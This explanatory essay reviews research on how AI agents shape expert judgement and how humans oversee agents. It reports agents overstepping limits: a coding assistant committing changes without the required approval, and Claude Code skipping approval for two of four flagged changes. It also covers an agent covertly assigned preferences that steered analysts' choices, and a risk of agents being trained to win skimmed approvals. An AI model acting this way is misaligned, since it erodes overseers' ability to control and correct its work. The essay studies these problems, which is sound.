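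The analysts do not seem to have kept control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations using only the coin flips for the analytical decisions, compared with 61% if they had always guessed the more common recommendation. A model fitted to 50 people can pick up chance patterns, so the 82% may not hold up in a larger trial. But the weighting example gives reason to expect some effect of this kind, because the earlier choices determine the estimate, which largely determines the advice.

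### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet when they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed the study was about AI's influence on people, but none suspected a coin flip.

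The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because someone asked why they weighted farms equally will normally give a reason for equal weights without saying who suggested it. The 52% figure is also less odd than it seems, because it concerns the recommendation, on which the agent had little direct effect. But the explanations would still mislead a client or a reviewer, who would see sound reasons and little sign that the agent had supplied them.

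People can be just as unreliable at reporting influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listing prices they showed to estate agents and students. The prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly credited their professional judgement.

### How far the result might generalise

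The main objection to the trial is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might present both options more evenly, and people might then follow it less. But it would probably still favour one, because when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed identical numbers under different descriptions of what the numbers were about. They reached a positive conclusion most often when the description fitted the model's prior beliefs, and least often when it went against them. So the hidden instructions probably changed the direction and strength of the agent's bias more than they created it.

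The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the most striking one, and late registration weakens that protection. This probably doesn't explain a 72-point effect in a randomised trial, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. Wright points out that seasoned farmers or board members might have been less willing to follow the agent. That seems plausible for choices like whether to use yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, where a farmer would probably already have an opinion. Research experience, self-rated skill, education and trust in AI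 did not reliably reduce the effect, but a trial with 50 people could clearly detect only a large difference.

### Working without the agent

凤凰网 also compares analyses done with and without AI. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of those done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

These differences in favour of using AI are large, but the trial can't show that AI caused them, because it randomised only what the agent favoured, not who worked with one. If the people behind the two sets of analyses differed in skill or experience, that alone could affect both speed and error rate. Measuring how much the agent helped would require randomly assigning analysts to work with or without it.

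The result is compatible with the 86% even if the agent deserves all the credit. The 55% and the 6% measure mistakes, and neither option for a decision in the table is a mistake. An analyst could therefore hand in cleaner code and sounder statistics with the agent's help, while the agent made most of the decisions that had no single right answer.

### A task with a hidden flaw

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when the agent's default answer is wrong. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists think aloud as they worked with the same agent. The task, taken from a real hiring assessment for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and present it in a notebook that combines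 code, results and explanation. Participants had 30 minutes, while job candidates had several days but no AI.

The data didn't record who had left, and participants were told this in the instructions. They therefore had to construct a substitute label, and the agent usually did so in a circular way, an error statisticians call label leakage. For example, it might label people as likely to leave if they work late and rarely meet their manager, then train a model to predict that label from late work and meetings with managers. The model would be more than 90% accurate because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but it would have learned nothing about who leaves.

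Of the 20 notebooks, 15 presented a trained model and so could have had the flaw, and 11 of those did.

Participants with more data-science expertise more often split the problem into parts, questioned its assumptions, steered the agent and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often handed over substantive decisions, copied and pasted text, and checked the output only superficially. Participants who delegated more completed more of the task than those who stayed more involved, but they understood the work less well and were more likely to submit an invalid solution.

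The time limit probably explains much of this trade-off. A single prompt was enough to get a complete-looking notebook from the agent, while reading the code, asking where the label came from and trying another approach all took time out of the half hour. People who steered might also have finished if they had been given the several days that job candidates had. Part of the link between delegation and invalid work also arises because people who didn't get as far as training a model couldn't have label leakage in their notebooks.

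The study had 20 participants and didn't randomly assign working styles, so it can't show whether steering improved the work or whether experts, who steer more, did better because they know more. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, a mismatch between words and behavior also seen in the Anthropic trial. Those who trusted the agent more felt more confident, but their notebooks received no better ratings.

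### What expertise adds to steering

Knowing data science seemed to help people question the agent in the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon study, while knowing causal inference gave little protection in the Anthropic trial. The type of decision may explain the difference. An expert can recognise that a circular label is wrong, but has no such reason to object to a sound argument for difference-in-differences, a respectable method they have probably used themselves. The comparison is rough because the first study included novices and the second recruited only people trained in the method.

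Data from ordinary use also suggest that expertise helps most when something goes wrong. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into errors, failed tests or other trouble, Anthropic found that 4% of those rated novice and 15% of those rated expert ended in verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Catching errors may not remain the expert's job for long. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find known errors in policy evaluations. Early reasoning models found about 30% of them, and by July 2026 the best model found 99%. A checker that good might well catch a circular label, but there would be no error to flag in a decision to weight farms by production. KIberblick makes the same point about human reviews that look only for mistakes. As checking improves,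 more of the expert's remaining work will consist of judgement calls, which the analysts in the trial mostly left to the agent.

### Steering when the agent frames the options

The analysts in the trial were steering by the usual description, since they worked alongside the agent for an hour, could overrule it at any point and approved each choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Formally, the analysts did make them. But counting who made each decision, as in the finding that people make 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions, doesn't show whether the assumption holds, because a transcript may well show the analyst deciding when the agent proposed a method and the analyst typed "yes".

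A stricter test is whether the work would have come out differently if the agent had favoured the other option. By that test, the agent's preference settled about 72% of the analytical choices. An analyst can be well informed about the work and still fail this test. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which draws on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to understand which methods the agent used. The analysts in the trial could mostly recall the methods used in their analyses, but many had never considered the alternative.

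Deferring in this way can be reasonable. The analysts were new to farming, both options were defensible, and the agent's choice may have been as good as any they would have made. Deferring may do no harm in a single report, but the risk grows when many analysts use the same model, because their conclusions will match and readers will take the agreement as independent confirmation. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that an apparent consensus could then reflect little more than the model's prior leanings.

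To steer a judgement call, then, the analyst must at least know that there was a choice and what the other option would have produced. Turner sets a similar standard for people who put their name on an analysis. They should be able to say why the choices fit the question and how different choices might change the conclusions. An agent can run the Greenfields figures with both weightings in minutes. The analyst would then have both results, 5.5% and 2.5%, and could ask the board whether it cares more about the average member or about total output. The board is better placed to answer that than the analyst or the agent.

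## The out-of-the-loop problem

Unlike the analysts in the Greenfields trial, who were present for every decision, an analyst who delegates is absent for most of them but may still have to step in. Suppose the agent has spent three hours on the home battery report when its market-size estimate turns out to be wrong. The analyst has to notice the error, find its cause and work out which later sections depend on the estimate, all in a document they didn't write. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people tend to do these things more slowly and less accurately when they have only monitored the work.

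### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account comes from process control, the running of chemical plants and power stations. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. The operators' remaining jobs are to monitor the automatic system, which people do badly, and to take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen when the plant is already behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual to run.

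Taking over is hard partly because a good operator relies on an up-to-date mental picture of the plant, which takes time to build. This picture consists of predictions and decisions more than raw readings. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time, and their skill may also have faded from lack of use.

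If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator monitoring it can't verify those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Similarly, an agent that can't find a seller's accounts can fill the gap with a figure from a trade blog and produce a table that looks complete. One traditional way to keep operators alert was to make them log readings by hand, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

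Staying involved has drawbacks too. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

*Ironies of Automation* presents an argument rather than an experiment, but it implies a testable hypothesis that passive monitoring weakens a person's understanding of the situation, which in turn makes them take over slowly or incorrectly.

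### From watching to taking over

Mica Endsley's work made "situation awareness" the standard term for that grasp. It means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. With the battery report, the analyst perceives the $4 billion market figure on page four, understands that it includes leased batteries, and anticipates that the recommendation will change if the client doesn't count leases.

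In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the chain with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, helped people make decisions at one of five levels of control:

| Level | What the expert system did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Decided alone |
| Decision support | Recommended an option | Decided |
| Consensual | Chose an option | Approved it before it took effect |
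| Monitored | Chose an option and went ahead | Could veto it |
| Full automation | Chose an option and went ahead | Watched |

Then the expert system failed, and people had to decide without it. Those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than those who had worked manually. These effects were smaller for people who had worked at intermediate levels of automation.

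The fully automated group had still perceived the basic facts, so they had not simply stopped looking. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer choose can see the options without comparing them and working out where each one leads, which they would do if they had to choose themselves. Memory researchers have similarly found that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

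On this account, intermediate control helped because approving or vetoing a choice still takes some thought. This may not be true with every agent. The Greenfields analysts approved each analytical choice, but many never considered the alternative.

Endsley and David Kaber divided control more finely in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a constantly changing simulation. The researchers varied whether the person or the computer monitored the displays, generated options, selected one and carried it out. While everything worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the selected option. But people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered worse when the automation failed.

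In contrast to the 1995 result, awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, perhaps because people then had more attention left for the displays. Workload was also lower. Performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

These experiments don't support a general rule that a medium amount of automation is best. The 1999 results also raise a doubt about steering, because giving up execution was what hurt recovery. People who steer an agent usually keep the choices and hand over the execution, as Claude Code users tended to do. An analyst who approves every heading of a report but writes none of it could have the same problem, since people often discover that two figures don't fit together by writing a paragraph about them.

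Other laboratory work supports the broad pattern. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), people responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target but left them in control of the weapon than when it did everything. The review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes experiments in which people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. It also compares being out of the loop with mind wandering, which lowers reading comprehension. This is only an analogy, but it suits knowledge work, where supervision consists largely of reading.

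### Long watches and rare errors

Norman Mackworth built his clock test in the 1940s to study why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. A pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. It jumped twice the usual distance about a dozen times each half-hour, and observers pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Over two hours, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

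Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person can't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore "humanly impossible". In Mackworth's clock test, though, most of the decline came early, and observers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the pointer's double jumps by the end. That detection rate would be far too low if the observer were a reactor's only protection, but it would be quite valuable in a second check on a market report.

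A separate effect depends on how rare the errors are. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as airport screeners search bags for weapons. People missed a larger share of the tools when fewer images contained one. This is called the prevalence effect, and the right-hand column below shows it for 1,000 images.

| Images containing a tool | Share of tools missed | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
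|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People gave up each search sooner when tools were rare. A more reliable agent might likewise make the analyst a worse checker, but fewer errors would reach the client because the agent would make fewer. So delegation may still be worthwhile even if a supervisor catches a smaller share of errors, but the lower catch rate is a reason not to rely on the supervisor when a single rare error would be disastrous.

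Some of the misses may be slips. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer, although Wolfe's group later found that the chance to correct it was not enough in harder searches. Analysts can go back to a draft, but they have a reason to only if something makes them suspect that they missed an error.

Making the system less reliable doesn't fully restore attention either. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

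### Eighteen experiments on the degree of automation

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely gave effect sizes. The team therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, it is

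*τ = (C − D) / N*

where *N* is the number of pairs of conditions, *C* the number of pairs in which more automation goes with a higher score, and *D* the number in which it goes with a lower one. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs. If the score rises with automation in two of them and falls in one, *τ* is 0.33.

| Measure | Experiments | Average *τ* with degree of automation | *p* |
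|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | <0.001 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |
| Performance after a failure, when people take over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |

More automation improved routine work and probably made it easier, but people did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, compares automation to a tree that helps while it stands but falls harder the taller it is.

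The evidence is stronger for the benefit than for the costs. All the *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction and so reach significance more easily. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Tau measures how consistently a score changes with automation but not how much it changes, so these figures can't show whether the everyday gains outweigh the occasional losses.

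Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was sharpest at the boundary between automation that only gathers and analyses information and automation that also selects an action. In the battery report, an agent crosses this boundary when it goes from estimating the market to recommending staying out of it. Across six experiments that spanned the boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and takeover performance was −0.90. This figure is less reliable than it looks because, judging by the results for individual experiments, only two of the six appear to have measured takeover performance, and members of the same team ran both.

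A larger experiment has since tested a similar boundary. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student judged which would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved the conflict by ordering one aircraft to climb and logged the change. The automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups. Students who had been judging the highlighted pairs resolved the missed conflicts faster.

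The students also resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting more fatigue or a heavier workload than usual for them. They resolved more when their trust was higher than usual, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust makes people complacent. An earlier study by the same team had found that rising trust slowed takeover, so the role of trust remains unclear.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

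Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students with little practice. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed nuclear crews following realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. A computerised system helped the crews with each procedure, and the degree of automation varied from manual upward. The crews' awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction. The expected effects on workload and performance during failures did not appear.

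Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the automation in this study never failed. A valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps people manage faults might well help more when it does more. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real loss.

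The measure of awareness was unusual too. Crews rated which plant readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues added that the crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight. Whether the trade-off holds in real control rooms is, for Wickens and colleagues, still an open question.

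In their rejoinder, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical. They see no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspect that the effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. Researchers also disagree about whether measures of awareness predict performance. Bakdash and colleagues reported that the correlation is weak, which *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) disputes.

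The objection about the valve is the strongest. It separates problems that an agent can help detect from errors the agent makes itself, and this distinction matters for knowledge work. If the largest battery seller publishes misleading accounts, an agent that compares them with other sources can help the analyst spot the problem, and a more capable agent should help more. If the agent misreads the accounts, the lumberjack effect describes the analyst's situation. The nuclear study is mainly evidence about the first case. Evidence about the second comes mostly from novices, and most experiments stage several failures in one session. People tend to detect later failures better than the first, so those experiments may understate how badly people handle a failure that comes after months of good results.

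### How developers oversee coding agents

Developers who use agents do more than watch and take over. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, monitoring it as it runs, and reviewing the result. The first two are active and happen before there is any work to inspect. By Endsley and Kiris's reasoning, they should help a developer understand what comes later, but the study didn't test this.

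The developers also took shortcuts, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the aim as efficient rather than perfect oversight, and relying on tests could be a sensible use of limited time. The evidence comes from interviews with heavy users, so it covers what they say they do but not how many errors they miss.

*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) documents what this shortcut can miss. Weber built an exam-grading application with an AI assistant and wrote none of the code by hand. Four features passed every automated test and then failed in use. One produced empty output because the language model's response was cut short, which the tests couldn't reveal because they used a stand-in for the model. In another case, edits to one exam appeared in a different exam. A person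 looking at the screen found the defect, which several hundred passing tests had not exposed. The researchers selected incidents that had caused trouble, so their account can't show how often passing tests mislead.

Developers seem aware of the risk. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 people who use coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years' programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code, which is close to a loss of situation awareness. Yet they didn't want to watch constantly. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected came up. Shukla and colleagues also cite a 48-person study in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end. But people could prefer checkpoints without catching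 more errors at them.

### When the agent doesn't stop

A checkpoint keeps a person involved only if the agent stops there. On the fifth day of Weber's project, the assistant was supposed to submit each change for approval before adding it to the main version of the code. This approval step was new, and no software enforced it. The assistant went through many steps of proposing, editing and committing in a single turn, often without the specifications and tests that the process required. Only five of that day's 39 code commits came with a specification. Nobody noticed the pattern at the time, though it was clear in the records afterwards.

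The next day a technical block stopped the assistant from writing directly to the main version. Of the 27 code changes made after that, 22 had a specification and 26 had a test. The researchers call this before-and-after comparison anecdotal. It concerns one developer, who had just discovered the problem and so had reason to be more careful.

Weber and colleagues call the underlying change an "oversight inversion". Earlier coding tools suggested a line at a time, so developers oversaw every change without extra effort. An agent can finish a long series of changes before anyone checks them, so oversight depends on something making the agent stop. In this case, the work was already in place when the planned moment for judgement arrived. This differs from the failures in Mackworth's and Endsley's experiments, because the developer didn't lose track out of boredom.

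A small test by Shukla and colleagues suggests that written instructions alone don't solve the problem. They gave Claude Code rules written for a cautious developer and had it complete two programming tasks that involved 11 file changes. A second AI model judged that four of them required the developer's approval under the rules. Claude Code asked about two and made the other two without asking. One run with four relevant changes is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, but it shows why a supervisor shouldn't assume that an agent will ask for approval when its instructions require it.

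### Approval fatigue

An agent that stops too often creates a different problem, approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with less and less scrutiny because there are many of them and nearly all are harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe it as a common result of the way coding agents ask for permission. Their position paper draws on earlier research, technical documentation and users' accounts, and contains no new measurements.

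The closest measured evidence is about medical software. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance of automated reminders fell by about 30% for each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Clinicians who ignore reminders and developers who stop paying attention to an agent both settle into whichever response takes least effort, but the clinician carries on as before, while the developer lets the agent act.

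A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's requests is harmful. A careful reviewer who catches every harmful one will approve 99.5% of requests, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. In an afternoon with sixty requests, there is about a 74% chance that none is harmful, in which case the two reviewers' records will be identical.

Better evidence would come from how long people spend on each request and whether they catch harmful requests that researchers have planted. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's actions become more complex. Shorter reviews could still reflect practice, since people learn to recognise a harmless file search at a glance. Planted requests would help separate practice from fatigue, because a practised reviewer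 would still catch them.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people poorly prepared to step in. Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents also wears down the attention, judgement and knowledge it requires. Agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can absorb them, so people fall back on quick judgements. Over time they get less practice at looking for evidence, and eventually they know too little about the work to see what is wrong with it.

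The experiments on monitoring support parts of this argument. People detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch, and novices usually do worse at taking over a task when more of it has been automated. But those experiments cover minutes or hours, while the claim concerns months or years. For the longer term, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of people using AI to do a task, rather than supervising an agent, and on users' reports that reviewing has become tedious. A direct test would measure how well people catch planted errors before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves over the same period.

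Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, which they present as a risk, not an observed effect. A tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. The system's developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to earn more approvals, so later versions produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. The next supervisor then has less reason to look closely.

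Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built, shows how part of such a loop could arise without retraining the language model. It learns when to ask for permission from a developer's approvals and refusals. After five approvals for one file, for example, it is less likely to ask about that file again. This saves time if the developer approved those changes carefully, but if they approved them because they were tired, Hedwig will reduce oversight where they have already stopped looking. Hedwig also takes account of how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could limit the problem, but its evaluation used simulated approval histories, not tired people.

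Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan that is still unfolding. The second is that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first reason is weaker for an agent that only drafts a report.

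Another objection is that better tools will make supervision easier. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that wrong explanations can still inspire trust. The most promising tool may be a second AI system that checks the first, since the best models now find nearly all the known errors in some kinds of analysis. Bainbridge proposed much the same in 1983, arguing that an automatic alarm should watch for rare faults because people can't do so reliably. But someone still had to notice when the alarm had stopped working, and an operator who had heard nothing from it for months would be unlikely to check.

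## What supervising and delegating do to skill

A person has to know the job well enough to see what an AI checker missed in order to notice that it has stopped working. Handing work to AI could weaken that knowledge by letting existing skills decay for lack of practice and by keeping people from developing new ones.

An analyst who built market estimates by hand for ten years and now only reviews an agent's estimates may become slower to notice when a total is too high. They would still know where to look, and practice might bring the skill back. An analyst who joined last year and has only ever reviewed an agent's estimates may never have learned that a leased battery can appear in two companies' accounts, and so could read the whole report attentively without finding anything to question.

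Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in a person's ability as

*ΔK = K₁ − K₀*

where *K₀* is what they can do without AI at the start and *K₁* what they can do without it after a period of use. Decay makes *ΔK* negative. A failure to form often doesn't, because a novice can learn something even from a task that AI mostly did. The loss shows up only in comparison with people who did the task unaided and learned more. The quality of the work people produce with AI's help reveals neither problem.

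### Airline pilots without their automation

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Automation now does much of the work of flying an airliner. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves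 it on to the next leg of the route.

| Task without the automation | Attempts with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Hand-flying: holding course on arrival | 1 of 48 |
| Hand-flying: holding speed on arrival | 7 of 48 |
| Hand-flying: holding altitude on arrival | 5 of 48 |
| Navigating: setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Navigating: identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
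| Navigating: staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Navigating: flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Hand-flying on arrival was not significantly worse than flying with the autopilot on. Navigation was much weaker, and only one pilot completed it without error. Nearly all could still tune in a beacon and fly to it, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

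The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of failures, then made instruments fail. Pilots almost always said that something was wrong, but many did not follow up. When one altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 pilots visibly checked the working ones, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who hadn't checked. An analyst can similarly sense that a forecast looks odd but not know which source to open.

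The contrast between hand-flying and thinking tasks fits the 1971 result, but it doesn't directly measure decay. Nobody had tested these pilots before they spent years with automation, and the navigation tasks may be harder. Hand-flying may also depend on practice more than a sample of 16 pilots can show. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 57 Airbus pilots and found that practice and training had a significant effect on how well they flew without a flight director.

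Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, so mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation. The researchers suggest that pilots keep these skills if they follow along while the automation works. But they measured both in the same session, so the same correlation would appear if some pilots were less attentive but had lost no skill.

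### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill decay from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-spotting AI system in late 2021. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

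Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors were busier, and their patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The fall was also largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates. Budzyń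 and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually high rates over three months are followed by more typical ones.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If they had only lost some unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it, since this system had raised detection by about 20% in a randomised trial. The drop in both groups suggests that the patients or the workload changed, though doctors who relied too much on the AI could also have searched less carefully whether or not they were using it.

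Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse faster than a loss of ability.

Later evidence hasn't confirmed the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* describes a prospective trial in Norway that tracked how often doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres. The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that a prospective trial, apparently the Norwegian one, found neither deskilling nor improvement.

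### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence on skill formation is stronger because researchers can assign novices at random. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two short programming tasks. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All the participants then took a quiz without AI on the concepts the tasks covered.

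Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.74 standard deviations, and it appeared at every level of programming experience. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

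The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill closest to checking an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin plausibly suggest that programmers without AI did better because they had to resolve more errors themselves. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself, so programmers learned what the quiz tested by fixing them.

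Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them by how they used it:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had it write the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
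| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. People chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations prevents the loss. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able, and might have scored well however they worked. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

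The trial lasted about an hour, and participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible. Someone who needed Trio for their job would have more reason and more chances to learn it. Shen and Tamkin reasonably expect agents to cause a larger loss than chat, since agents require even less involvement, but they didn't test this.

### Other tasks and longer follow-ups

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result with arithmetic. In its first experiment, 354 people solved fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant for some of them. Typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. When these people later had to work without the assistant, they did worse than the others and gave up more readily. This was probably because the others had practiced more, not because the assistant's users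 had lost skill in a single session.

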